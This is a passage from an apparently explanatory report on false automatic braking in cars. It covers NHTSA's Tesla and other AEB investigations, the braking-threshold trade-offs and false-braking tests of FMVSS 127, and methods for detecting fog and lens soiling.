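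The reports suggest that shadows may have caused the braking, but they do not show that they did. NHTSA does not give the percentage of reports that mention shadows or estimate how much cruise-control driving takes place on sunny roads with shadows. As with the worn lines in the OpenLKA failures, nobody can tell whether shadows raised the risk without both figures.

The evidence on whether removing radar increased false braking is also incomplete. NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data "aligned with" the move to cameras alone in mid-2021. One owner told the Post that false braking had been very rare in a 2017 Model X but happened every day in a 2021 Model Y. However, a newer car also differs in its software and in how its owner uses it. A better comparison would count false braking events per mile with cruise control on, in 2021 cars built just before and just after the change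 and running the same software. In 2022 NHTSA asked Tesla for each car's production date, software version and mileage with the system engaged, which would allow much of this comparison, but the closing summary doesn't include one.

According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2021), recall 21V846 in October 2021 covered 11,728 cars with a new software release for testers of Full Self-Driving. When a car woke from a low-power mode, two of its chips could lose communication with each other, and the networks that process video then ran irregularly. They could assign a negative speed to other vehicles, which led to false collision warnings and false automatic emergency braking.

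Misjudging the speed of the car ahead can make software predict a crash when there is no danger. Suppose two cars are 50 metres apart, both travelling in the same direction at 30 metres a second, so they will not collide. If the software in the rear car calculates that the front car is moving backwards at 5 metres a second, it will calculate a closing speed of 35 metres a second and predict a crash in 1.4 seconds.

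Tesla reproduced this fault on the day the first reports arrived and began sending out a fix the next day. It had received 39 reports that might be related and knew of no crashes. Every affected car had the fix by 12 November, so this fault cannot explain complaints about braking after that date. The recall may have made other owners more likely to report false braking. The Post counted 107 such complaints in the three months before its article, compared with 34 in the preceding 22 months. NHTSA noted that complaints coincided with the recall and with press coverage.

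### Is losing 15 miles an hour a low hazard?

NHTSA closed the case partly because it saw a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers". It reasoned that the cars stayed in their lanes and that the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision. A simple calculation can test the claim about the gap.

Fifteen miles an hour is 6.7 metres a second. Losing it in 2 seconds means a deceleration of 3.35 metres per second squared, or about 0.34 *g*. If the driver behind starts to brake 1.5 seconds later and brakes equally hard, the following car remains 6.7 metres a second faster for the equivalent of 1.5 seconds:

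gap lost = speed lost × follower's delay = 6.7 × 1.5 ≈ 10 metres

| Speed lost | Gap lost with a 1.5-second delay | Gap lost with a 2.5-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 6.7 m | 11.2 m |
| 15 mph | 10.1 m | 16.8 m |
| 20 mph | 13.4 m | 22.4 m |

At 65 miles an hour, a driver who keeps one second behind has a gap of 29 metres, enough for every case in the table. A driver half a second behind has 14.5 metres, which is enough with a delay of 1.5 seconds, but a distracted driver who takes 2.5 seconds would hit a car that lost 15 or 20 miles an hour. The table assumes that the Tesla stays at its lower speed, but its driver can reduce the loss of gap by pressing the accelerator quickly. A following vehicle that brakes more gently than the Tesla loses more of the gap.

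This supports the agency's conclusion for a typical event with an attentive driver behind, but not for every event on a busy road. Some events were also harsher. An owner quoted in FenderBender's *NHTSA Requests Tesla Response by June 20 on 'Phantom Braking'* reported slowing from 80 to 69 miles an hour in under a second, which is more than 0.5 *g*, and said "my head snapped forward". If the driver behind braked equally hard after a delay of 1.5 seconds, the gap would shrink by only about 7 metres, because the loss depends on the total speed lost. The force matters more for its effect on the people in the car and how much it startles the driver.

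The absence of known crashes is stronger evidence than the calculation. By the rule used for clean test runs, 25,900 independent events without a crash would put the crash rate below about one in 8,600 events. That figure assumes that Tesla or the owner would learn of any crash and link it to the braking. After a rear-end collision, the driver behind may not know that the car in front braked with no obstacle ahead.

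More precise figures exist but are not public. In *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), NHTSA asked Tesla for the speeds, duration, and average and peak deceleration in each of 148 video clips identified as false slowdowns. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla sought permanent confidentiality for the marked parts of its reply.

### What falling complaints can prove

In February and March 2022 Tesla released two updates aimed at unexpected slowing. Incident reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) gives this fall, along with the low hazard, as the agency's reason for closing the case. But the number of complaints is the product of three things:

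complaints = miles driven with the system on × false braking events per mile × share of events that owners report

Only the middle term measures whether the software improved. The share of events reported is small and can change easily. The owner in complaint 11467841 described two to five events in every 30 miles. At that rate, 1,000 miles of highway driving would produce 67 to 167 events, but perhaps only one complaint. Owners may stop reporting because they have already complained, have become used to the braking, or no longer use cruise control on the roads where it happens. Reporting may also fall as press coverage fades.

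| Date | Owner complaints to NHTSA so far |
|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 99 |
| 16 February 2022 | 314 (closing summary) or 354 (opening summary) |
| 4 May 2022 | 758 |
| 29 June 2026 | 1,182 |

Complaints more than doubled between February and May 2022, while Tesla was releasing the updates. News of the investigation may have prompted owners to report older events, so this rise does not show that the updates failed. But the problem had not disappeared by June, when the owner of a 2021 Model 3 reported two sudden slowdowns under cruise control in vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11470806* (2022). If the yearly figures also count owner complaints, about 357 more arrived between May 2022 and the end of 2023. A decline that slow looks more like the result of a series of software improvements, less reporting, or both than of a single fix in March 2022.

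The fall is still some evidence of improvement. Drivers may ignore mild slowing once they are used to it, but they are less likely to ignore violent braking, so severe events have probably become rarer. To show that an update was responsible, an investigator would compare events per mile in the same cars before and after it, preferably while some cars had not yet received it. NHTSA (2024) took a step towards this by asking Tesla to chart its software releases against the number of affected cars, but the agency has not published the chart.

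NHTSA closed the case without requiring Tesla to do anything. It said this was not a finding that no safety defect exists, and it kept the right to act later.

### Emergency braking at Honda, Volkswagen and Daimler

Investigations of other manufacturers concern AEB and include crashes. All four have reached the engineering analysis stage, which is required before NHTSA can demand a recall (Carrier Management, 2024).

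| Vehicles | Sensors | Reports | Reports of a crash | Injury incidents | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V 2017–22 and Accord 2018–22, about 3 million | Radar and camera | 2,876 | 47 | 93 | Engineering analysis since April 2024, no recall found |
| Honda Insight 2019–22 and Passport 2019–23, about 295,000 | Radar and camera | 475 | 3 | 2 or 3 | Pending in December 2025, no recall |
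| Volkswagen Atlas 2019, about 101,000 | Not named by NHTSA | 187 | 1 | 4 | Pending in March 2026, no recall |
| Freightliner Cascadia and Western Star 5700 lorries 2017–22, about 250,000 | Not named by NHTSA | 347 | 24 | 13 | Engineering analysis since October 2025 |

The list of Honda's sensors comes from CBT News, which describes the company's AEB in general. The dated statuses for the Insight, Passport and Atlas come from two complaint-site pages, *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002* and *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*. NHTSA has not attributed any of these four cases to shadows. For the Hondas, it is as reasonable to start by checking for a metal plate or a false radar target as for a camera error.

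The totals are hard to compare with Tesla's because Tesla supplied so many incidents from its own data, so owner complaints to NHTSA are a fairer basis for comparison. Of the 1,294 complaints about the CR-V and Accord that NHTSA had received by April 2024, 31 alleged a crash. At that rate, the 1,182 complaints about Teslas would have included about 28 crashes, but the agency found none. AEB brakes harder than cruise control, which probably explains part of the difference. The cars also differ in their sensors and in where people drive them, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of harder braking.

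Honda told NHTSA that some customers may not have understood the system and its limits, but many owners reported that dealers could not reproduce the braking or had called it normal. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) on the Insight and Passport and its *ODI Resume* (2024) on the Volkswagen Atlas record the same disagreement. A dealer's short test drive proves little about a fault that occurs only in a particular place, light or traffic. A draft of Volkswagen's *Technical Service Bulletin* (2023) provides for a customer questionnaire and an engineering review, which are more likely to capture those details. Volkswagen has since settled four class actions over its AEB while denying any defect, according to the AI Incident Database.

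Comparing similar vehicles has narrowed the search for a cause. The 2019 Atlas had the highest rate of reports among comparable Volkswagens, while the 2018 model's rate was ordinary, so NHTSA dropped the 2018 model from the next stage of its investigation. Roads and sunlight did not change between model years, so a difference in the car's hardware or software is a more promising explanation.

Daimler sold the same lorry models with different AEB systems. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) on those lorries found similar failure rates in all three versions of Daimler's Detroit Assurance system. Lorries of the same model and year with another system, Wabco OnGuard, had a significantly lower rate of claims. This suggests that the braking system matters more than the roads, unless fleets with OnGuard drive different routes or report fewer faults.

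Daimler told the agency that the vast majority of false activations are very short and reduce speed by 5 miles an hour. By the calculation above, such an activation shortens the gap to a driver behind by only about 3.4 metres. The 347 reports include 24 crashes, one of them in a report with a fatality. NHTSA has not established that false braking caused them all, but a few activations can be severe even when most are mild. An investigator therefore needs the hardest braking events in the log as well as the typical ones.

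## Setting and testing the braking threshold

Engineers can prevent much false braking by raising the braking threshold, which is the amount of evidence the software needs before it brakes. The car will then brake late, or not at all, for some real obstacles, so it will prevent fewer crashes.

### One error in a million checks

Suppose the software checks the road ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour. If one check in a million wrongly reports an obstacle, the car brakes unnecessarily about once every 28 hours of driving. Someone who drives 300 hours a year would experience false braking about 11 times a year.

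Crashes are much rarer. US police recorded nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes involving light vehicles in 2019, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles that year, so there was one such crash per 1.5 million miles, or per 50,000 hours at 30 miles an hour. In that time, the software described above would brake unnecessarily about 1,800 times. AEB should also brake in near misses that nobody reports, but even if those are 100 times as common as crashes, false braking would outnumber useful braking by about 18 to 1.

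The table shows the trade-off for an imaginary detector that scores each check. The scores for empty road and for real obstacles each follow a bell curve, and their centres are seven standard deviations apart.

| False alarms | Driving time between false alarms | Real obstacles missed in one check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 checks | 2.8 hours | 0.3 percent |
| 1 in 1 million | 28 hours | 1.2 percent |
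| 1 in 10 million | 280 hours | 3.6 percent |
| 1 in 100 million | 2,800 hours | 8.2 percent |

A better detector can reduce both missed obstacles and false alarms. If the two curves were eight standard deviations apart, a detector set to give one false alarm in 10 million checks would miss 0.3 percent of obstacles.

In theory, the car should brake when the probability of a crash exceeds

harm of needless braking ÷ (harm of needless braking + harm that correct braking prevents)

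If correct braking prevents 99 times as much harm as needless braking causes, the threshold is 1 percent. But when the car brakes at exactly that probability, it brakes needlessly 99 times out of 100. Few drivers would put up with this, so a practical threshold has to be higher.

The formula also needs a true probability. Engineers can treat a network's confidence of 0.6 as a 60 percent chance of an obstacle only if recorded driving shows that an obstacle was there in about 60 percent of such cases. They should check this separately for shade and rain, where the same confidence may be less reliable.

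### What waiting for more frames costs

Software can ignore a detection until it has appeared in several camera frames in a row. This works very well against random errors. If one frame in 1,000 contains a false obstacle and the errors are independent, only one pair of consecutive frames in a million will have a false obstacle in both.

Errors caused by a shadow are not independent, because the shadow is still there in the next frame. Suppose that when the network mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, it has a 95 percent chance of repeating the mistake a tenth of a second later. The table compares independent errors with shadow errors at ten frames a second. It also shows how the delay affects a car travelling at 70 miles an hour towards a real, stationary obstacle. Without the delay, the car would brake at 0.7 *g* and stop just short of the obstacle.

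| Frames required | Extra distance before braking | Impact speed | False braking from random errors | Misread shadows that still cause braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 36 times an hour | 100 percent |
| 2 | 3.1 m | 15 mph | Once in 28 hours | 95 percent |
| 3 | 6.3 m | 21 mph | Once in 28,000 hours | 90 percent |
| 5 | 12.5 m | 29 mph | Practically never | 81 percent |
| 10 | 28.2 m | 44 mph | Practically never | 63 percent |

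Each 0.1 second of waiting costs about 3 metres. The impact speed rises steeply at first because a braking car covers its last few metres slowly:

impact speed = √(2 × deceleration × initial speed × delay)

Random errors have almost disappeared by the third frame, and waiting longer to brake mostly makes real crashes worse. To reject a shadow, the software needs a different kind of evidence, such as whether the supposed object's estimated height stays the same as the car approaches.

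The software can wait to confirm an obstacle and still stop the car in time if the camera detects the obstacle early enough. At 70 miles an hour, a car braking at 0.7 *g* needs 71 metres to stop. If the camera detects a stopped car at 100 metres, the software has 0.9 seconds to check nine more frames before it must brake. If rain cuts the detection distance to 75 metres, it has only 0.1 seconds. On a wet road that limits braking to 0.5 *g*, the car needs the full 100 metres to stop. Engineers should therefore base the wait on the time remaining instead of requiring a fixed number of frames.

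### Other ways to limit false braking

While the software waits, it can warn the driver and brake lightly. At 70 miles an hour, the car travels 15.6 metres in half a second. If it brakes at 0.3 *g* during that time, it stops about 7 metres sooner than if it had only waited. If there is no obstacle, the car has slowed by only 3 miles an hour, and the gap to a driver behind who reacts after 1.5 seconds has shrunk by about 2 metres.

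Early warnings also cause false alarms, which can teach drivers to ignore the warnings. NHTSA gives the example of a car travelling at 60 km/h towards the path of a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h. If the car brakes at 0.7 *g*, it has to start braking 1.2 seconds before it would reach the pedestrian's path. At that moment the pedestrian is about 2.9 metres from the side of the car's path, probably between the pavement and the traffic lane. One second earlier, the pedestrian would still be on the pavement, and the software would have to predict whether they meant to cross.

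A permanent limit on braking force also makes false braking milder, but it weakens correct braking just as much. With a limit of 0.4 *g*, the car needs 125 metres to stop from 70 miles an hour instead of 71. The system can instead limit how much speed the car may lose before the software confirms the obstacle. This weakens correct braking less, because full braking force remains available.

When a car has a second sensor, engineers have to choose what it does if only one of the two detects an obstacle. Suppose the camera misses 2 percent of obstacles and the radar 3 percent, and their errors are independent. A car that brakes only when both detect an obstacle misses about 5 percent. A car that brakes when either does misses only 0.06 percent, but it brakes for the false alarms of both. A compromise is to brake lightly when one sensor detects an obstacle and hard only when both do.

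NHTSA expects carmakers to meet its new standard mostly through software, but estimates that 5 percent of new light vehicles will need an added radar, which would cost about $72 million a year in total. If sales are about 16 million vehicles a year, that is roughly $90 for each vehicle that needs a radar.

Carmakers can also store a map of places where their cars have braked falsely, and require stronger evidence of an obstacle before a car brakes there. This works well for fixed features such as bridges and metal road joints. It helps less with shadows, which move with the sun, and doesn't help with a steel plate that a road crew has just laid. The system should never turn braking off completely at a mapped location, because traffic can stop there too.

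Letting the driver cancel the braking with the accelerator helps only if the driver reacts quickly. A car braking at 0.7 *g* slows by 15 miles an hour in the second it may take a surprised driver to find the pedal. The software also can't treat every touch of the accelerator as a command to stop braking, because a frightened driver may press it by mistake in a real emergency.

### The tests for false braking

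Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which NHTSA issued in May 2024, is the first US standard to require AEB on all new cars and light trucks. It includes two tests for false braking:

- **Steel plate:** The car drives over a plate 2.4 metres by 3.7 metres and 25 millimetres thick, lying flat in its lane. Road crews use such plates to cover trenches.
- **Parked cars:** The car passes between two stationary dummy cars that stand 4.5 metres apart, one on each side of its lane.

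Testers run both tests at 80 kilometres an hour in daylight, with and without pressing the brake. The runs with the brake pressed matter because automatic emergency braking (AEB) can add force to the driver's own braking, so a false detection could turn gentle braking into a hard stop. The car fails if AEB adds more than 0.25 *g* of deceleration at its peak.

Consumer Reports asked for a limit of zero instead of 0.25 *g*, because passengers notice braking at that level. NHTSA replied that low levels of deceleration are hard to distinguish from the effects of wind and engine drag, and are unlikely to cause a crash. But a car braking at just under 0.25 *g* can lose about 11 miles an hour in 2 seconds and still pass. Some of the slowdowns that Tesla owners reported were below the limit, such as a loss of 10 miles an hour in 3 seconds (0.15 *g*). A loss of 15 miles an hour in 2 seconds (0.34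 *g*) would fail.

Neither procedure requires a shadow, a wet road, a bridge, a crest or an oncoming lorry, so a camera-based car could pass both tests and still brake for bridge shadows. A steel plate is mainly a problem for radar, and NHTSA describes it as a known difficulty for some sensing technologies.

UN Regulation 152, which applies to AEB in many other countries, has a similar test between parked cars. It also has scenarios on curved roads and in turns. When Porsche asked NHTSA to adopt the UN tests, the agency acknowledged that these scenarios are relevant to real driving. None of the scenarios, as NHTSA describes them, involves shadows or rain.

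NHTSA says its tests are "by no means comprehensive" and set only a minimum. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main US carmakers' group, objected that two scenarios are a poor guide to false braking on real roads. A suppliers' group added that a carmaker could program a car to pass any specific test. NHTSA answered that no set of tests can cover every circumstance, and that the two scenarios at least stop old faults from returning. Both objections have merit, but they support testing on more varied roads, where a carmaker cannot predict each scene.

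The number of runs is another weakness. NHTSA may repeat a test as often as it likes, and the car has to pass every time. But if the agency runs each test once with braking and once without, passing all four runs rules out only false-braking rates above about 53 percent in those scenarios.

NHTSA considered two alternatives. The first was to require carmakers to keep documents showing that they had followed recognised safety processes to prevent false braking. The agency preferred to test the finished car, and said it could demand such documents in an investigation anyway. The second was to require cars to store data whenever AEB cut their speed by more than 20 kilometres an hour. Volkswagen objected that judging whether the braking was justified would usually require camera images, which most current cars cannot store. The threshold would also have excluded milder events, such as the speed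 reductions of 8 kilometres an hour that Daimler calls typical of its lorries.

### Will the US rule cause more false braking?

FMVSS 127 requires a car to avoid touching a dummy car at speeds up to 80 kilometres an hour, or 100 if the driver also brakes, and a dummy pedestrian at up to 65. Carmakers argue that this will force their cars to brake earlier, while the danger is still uncertain. Honda gave the example of a car parked on the right side of a road that curves left. From a distance, the parked car is straight ahead, although the road leads past it.

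NHTSA called the concern hypothetical and replied that a well-designed system can work out the shape of the road, gather more information as it gets closer, and use a second sensor. It added that false braking can count as a safety defect, so carmakers remain responsible for preventing it. But the agency's false-braking tests do not include a bend.

Several carmakers asked NHTSA to allow low-speed contact in the tests. A calculation shows how much time this would give the software. For a car that approaches a pedestrian at 60 kilometres an hour and brakes at 0.7 *g*:

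| Contact speed allowed | Origin of the figure | Braking can start later by |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | Carmakers' petitions after the rule | 0.03 seconds |
| 15 km/h | Honda | 0.08 seconds |
| 25 km/h | Alliance for Automotive Innovation | 0.21 seconds |
| 40 km/h | Highest contact speed under UN Regulation 152, according to comments on the US rule | 0.54 seconds |

The proposals from US carmakers would give the software at most two more frames. In 0.21 seconds, a pedestrian walks about 30 centimetres, which is little help in predicting whether they will step into the road. So the no-contact rule is a weak reason to expect much more false braking.

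Higher test speeds require automatic emergency braking (AEB) to start earlier. In 2016, 20 carmakers voluntarily committed to fitting AEB, with tests at up to 40 kilometres an hour. At 0.7 *g*, a car has to start braking 0.8 seconds before impact to stop from that speed, but 1.6 seconds before to stop from 80. At 1.6 seconds, the obstacle is farther away, so it covers less of the camera image, and the driver may still intend to steer around it. NHTSA doubts that last-moment steering is often the safest choice, because it needs a free lane beside the car and a driver who can handle the manoeuvre at speed.

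Requiring a car to avoid contact in every run may also push carmakers towards a lower threshold, because braking earlier is the easiest way to gain a safety margin. Many carmakers had wanted a car to pass if it succeeded in five of seven runs. A car that avoids contact in 95 percent of runs would pass that test 99.6 percent of the time, but would complete all seven runs without contact only 70 percent of the time.

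NHTSA's evidence that carmakers can meet the rule comes from tests of six 2023 models. The Toyota Corolla Hybrid avoided the pedestrian dummy in every scenario. In the tests of braking for a car ahead, the best performer passed every condition except the hardest, in which it succeeded in two of five runs. These results show that some cars can stop in time, but not how often the same cars brake unnecessarily on ordinary roads.

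The agency also argues that carmakers have a strong incentive to prevent false braking and have done so with earlier technologies without specific requirements. The investigations of Honda, Volkswagen and Daimler weaken that argument. The rule's demanding braking tests encourage carmakers to make their systems brake early, while its two tests for false braking are easy to pass. An increase in false braking is therefore plausible if detectors do not improve, though nobody has yet shown how large it would be.

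### The rule's status in December 2026

In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a November reply to petitions that has the same title as the rule, NHTSA refused to allow low-speed contact or repeat runs. It also kept the ban on any control whose only purpose is to switch AEB off, though a carmaker may still let another function, such as a towing mode, deactivate it. Drivers whose cars brake for no reason will therefore have no simple way to stop it, which makes a low rate of false braking more important.

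According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), the Alliance's president said the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers", and the group challenged it in court on 17 January 2025. The case has been on hold since February 2025. A new administration had meanwhile frozen pending regulations, and NHTSA (2025) delayed the effective date of the November amendments. The freeze did not change carmakers' deadline.

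On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving that deadline from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and from 2030 to 2032 for small manufacturers. The 2029 date stands until the agency adopts a final rule, although NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* describes the change as an extension. The public has 60 days from the proposal's official publication to comment.

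NHTSA said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In early tests, 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. This supports the carmakers' claim that the standard is hard to meet, but not their claim that it causes false braking. The agency is asking for data on the second claim, including on the risks of unexpected braking.

The president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety responded to the extension in the group's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes the group as calling the change "an unnecessary delay". NHTSA estimated in 2024 that the rule would save at least 362 lives a year, so a two-year delay could lead to more deaths even if carmakers use the time to reduce false braking.

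Most new cars will have AEB in the meantime. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), the 20 manufacturers now fit it to nearly all the vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States. The delay affects how well AEB must perform and whether it must pass any federal test for false braking.

### Why complaint counts do not give a rate

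Calculating the rate of false AEB activation requires a count of events, the distance driven and a definition of "false". The US defect investigations provide only counts of reports. If the Honda CR-Vs and Accords under investigation had averaged 48,000 miles each, there would be one report per 50 million miles driven.

The cars would brake unnecessarily about once every 50,000 miles if owners reported one event in 1,000, or about once every 500,000 miles if they reported one in 100. Some reports may describe braking that was correct but surprised the driver.

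The definition of a false braking event can change the result just as much. Counting every brief touch of the brakes gives a much higher number than counting only events that cut the speed by 20 kilometres an hour. Mitsubishi told NHTSA that false activation has no clear, objective definition. A carmaker that publishes a rate should therefore state the smallest event it counted, who judged the events, and how many miles the cars drove in each kind of weather and light.

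### An acceptance test for shade and rain

A carmaker or regulator could test for false braking on public roads as follows:

1. Choose many routes in two categories. "Shadow-rich" means direct sun and at least one shadow across the lane per kilometre, from trees, bridges or buildings. "Wet" means a visible film of water on the road, with half the distance at night. No single site should account for more than 1 percent of the distance.
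2. Drive the same routes when they are dry and overcast, to show how much shade and water add.
3. Count every AEB activation, and every slowdown under cruise control that exceeds 0.2 *g* or costs more than 5 miles an hour without a driver's command, a lower speed limit or a bend to explain it.
4. Have two people judge each event from video without knowing the software version. An event is false if nothing on or near the car's path called for braking. If they disagree, count it as false.
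5. With the same software and threshold, drive towards dummy cars in shade and on wet roads. Otherwise a carmaker could pass by making the system brake for almost nothing.

Reasonable starting targets are fewer than one false slowdown per 5,000 kilometres under cruise control and fewer than one false AEB activation per 100,000 kilometres. AEB needs the stricter target because it brakes harder. The table gives the distance needed in each category to show with 95 percent confidence that the system meets the target. The tester has to choose a row before starting the test.

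| False events allowed | Distance for the cruise control target | Distance for the AEB target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 km | 300,000 km |
| 1 | 23,700 km | 474,000 km |
| 3 | 38,800 km | 775,000 km |

Test drivers can cover the distances needed to test cruise control. For automatic emergency braking, the carmaker can run the new software in customers' cars, with their consent, so that it records when it would have braked but does not control the brakes. If 1,000 cars each drive 50 kilometres a day, and a tenth of that distance is on roads with many shadows, they cover 300,000 kilometres of such roads in 60 days. The cars need to save a few seconds of video from around each moment when the software would have braked, which older models may not be able to do.

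Cars that meet the AEB target will still sometimes brake falsely. Three million such cars, each driven 19,000 kilometres a year with a tenth of that distance in shadow-rich conditions, would produce up to 57,000 false activations a year in those conditions alone. A carmaker therefore has to keep counting false activations after the cars go on sale.

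## Detecting poor visibility and choosing the system's response

A braking threshold that works on a clear day can leave too little time to stop in fog, because the camera detects a stopped car only at a much shorter distance. A car therefore needs to detect when visibility is too poor for its cameras and have a planned response.

### Driving with 80 metres of visible road

Suppose fog leaves 80 metres of visible road and the car is travelling at 70 miles an hour, or 31.3 metres a second. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared:

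stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 47 + 82 ≈ 129 metres

If a stopped vehicle appears at the limit of the view, the car will still be doing about 54 miles an hour when it hits it. The highest speed *v* from which the driver can stop within a distance *d*, with reaction time *t* and deceleration *a*, is

*v* = √((*a* × *t*)² + 2 × *a* × *d*) − *a* × *t*

For 80 metres this gives 23.3 metres a second, or about 52 miles an hour. A slower reaction or a wet road lowers this speed.

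| Visible road | 1.5 s reaction, 6 m/s² | 2.5 s reaction, 6 m/s² | 1.5 s reaction, wet road (4.9 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 38 mph | 31 mph | 36 mph |
| 80 m | 52 mph | 43 mph | 48 mph |
| 120 m | 67 mph | 58 mph | 62 mph |
| 150 m | 77 mph | 67 mph | 71 mph |

"Visible road" here means the distance at which the software, or the driver, can reliably detect a stopped vehicle. Meteorological visibility, the distance at which 5 percent of the light gets through, is usually longer, because a grey car may disappear from the image at a much shorter distance.

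### Finding dirt and drops on the lens

A neural network can label every pixel of a camera image as clear, blurred, distorted or blocked. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Beránek, Diviš and Gruber, 2025) compares nine such networks on WoodScape, a public image set from the parts supplier Valeo. The best network labelled 94.0 percent of pixels correctly. An earlier method that labelled blocks of 4 by 4 pixels scored 87.4 percent. The two scores are not directly comparable because the earlier method's developers used all 76,448 pictures, of which only 5,000 are public.

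The public set also had faults that can distort scores. It contains runs of seven or eight pictures of the same scene, and Valeo had split some runs between the training and test sets. A network could therefore score well by recognising scenes from its training data. Beránek and colleagues split the pictures again, keeping each run within one set. They also found 685 pictures with plainly wrong labels and about 1,375 with inconsistent ones, such as the same dirt labelled "transparent" in one picture and "semi-transparent" in another.

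Even with perfect labels, the share of pixels labelled correctly can be a misleading score. A car 80 metres away covers only about 0.1 percent of the image from a typical forward camera with a 50-degree view, so a network could label 99.9 percent of pixels correctly and still miss the one drop that hides the car. Engineers should therefore score the part of the image that contains the lane ahead separately from the sky and the verges. This method also does not detect fog or glare, so the view may be poor even when the lens is clean.

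### Estimating visible range from contrast

Fog makes a distant object's brightness approach that of the fog. The object's contrast, which is the difference between its brightness and the fog's divided by the fog's brightness, shrinks with distance *d* as e^(−β*d*), the same formula used earlier for lane markings. β is the density of the fog and is about 3 divided by the meteorological visibility.

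A moving car can measure β by observing one object from two distances. Suppose a road sign has a contrast of 0.10 at 60 metres and 0.21 at 40 metres:

β = ln(0.21 ÷ 0.10) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.037 per metre

The visibility is then about 81 metres. The calculation needs the brightness of the fog, and an error in that carries over into β.

*Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (Ding, Mota and colleagues, 2025) describes software that estimates the fog's brightness and density together. It tracks points in the scene with a pair of cameras, then looks for the values that best explain how each point's brightness changes as the car approaches. On three sets of simulated images, with visibility of 30 to 80 metres, the typical errors in fog density were 9, 11 and 21 percent, compared with 66 to 84 percent for an earlier method on the same images.

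With an error of 21 percent, the estimate for a true visibility of 80 metres could be from 66 to 101 metres. A car that treated this estimate as the length of road it could see would choose a speed between 46 and 60 miles an hour instead of 52. Older methods were coarser. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021), a survey, describes a network that sorts visibility into under 50 metres, 50 to 150 metres, and over 150 metres. Safe speeds within the middle range vary from 38 to 77 miles an hour.

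The newer method works only in daytime fog, mist or haze, because rain and snow vary too much from place to place for the formula. It did worse in countryside with few distinct features and among vehicles moving at about the car's own speed, as is normal on a motorway. In one simulated town with 30 metres of visibility, the tracking software lost track of the car's position and gave no estimate. Ding and colleagues also recorded more than 40 minutes of driving in fog and mist. The method's estimates followed visible changes in the fog, but the team had no instrument readings of its density, so they could judge the results only by eye.

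### Checking agreement between frames and between cameras

Software can use the car's speed and steering to predict where a lane line should appear in the next frame. If the line appears half a metre away from that position, the detection in at least one of the two frames is wrong. The same comparison can reveal dirt, which stays still in the image while the road moves. If two cameras have overlapping views, the software can also check that both place the line at the same position on the road.

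Yang and colleagues compared lane displays with openpilot's confidence, which gives a rough idea of how often two systems on the same car disagree. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two signals agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.21 overall, 0.12 for Toyota, 0.26 for Hyundai and 0.57 for Honda. Part of the disagreement may come from the way each maker programs its display, so these figures don't measure the cameras alone.

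When the two cameras disagree, something is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which camera to trust. Agreement is even less informative, because fog, low sun and a ghost line affect both cameras. Yang and colleagues tested how much such shared errors could distort their results. Shared errors had inflated their estimate of the display's sensitivity, which fell from 0.47 to as low as 0.39 when they accounted for those errors.

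Checking for agreement over time has the same weakness, because a tar strip that runs along the lane will appear where the software predicts it, frame after frame.

### When a model is confident and wrong

A network's confidence can be high when its answer is wrong, and this is the main reason not to use confidence as the only test of visibility. Many networks calculate confidence by comparing scores for the answers they have learned. Suppose a network gives "clear road" a score of 4 and "obstacle" a score of 1. A standard formula turns these into a confidence:

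e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + e¹) = 0.95

The confidence depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so it can still be 95 percent when glare has hidden a stopped lorry and neither answer fits the image well.

Confidence is still useful. In the data from Yang and colleagues, openpilot's confidence was below 50 percent in 8 percent of seconds on clear markings, 13 percent on faded ones, 18 percent on low-contrast ones and 24 percent on covered ones. They estimate that it was below 50 percent in 80 percent of the seconds when markings were hard to perceive, so a 50 percent threshold would miss one in five of them. The true share missed could be higher, because their estimate of which seconds were difficult closely follows openpilot's confidence.

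**Estimating uncertainty.** Engineers can train several networks separately and measure how much their answers differ. On a clear road, five networks might place the right-hand line between 1.78 and 1.82 metres from the car. In fog, their answers might range from 1.2 to 2.1 metres, and that 0.9-metre spread would be a reason to distrust the average. But if all five were trained on similar images, they may detect the same false line and show almost no spread. Running five networks also takes about five times as much computing power as running one.

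**Recognising unfamiliar scenes.** Software can convert each training picture into a list of numbers that describes its content, do the same for a new picture, and measure how far the new list is from all the others. A large distance suggests a scene unlike any in training, such as a road under volcanic ash. Because such scenes are rare, even a good detector can raise more false alarms than correct ones. It will also miss hazards that look familiar, since a faded line in drizzle may resemble thousands of training pictures.

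Published numbers for these two methods are of little use for judging cars on sale. Yang and colleagues point out that researchers have tested the methods on prototypes or selected sets of images, not on the status that production cars display.

### Using wipers, rain sensors and maps

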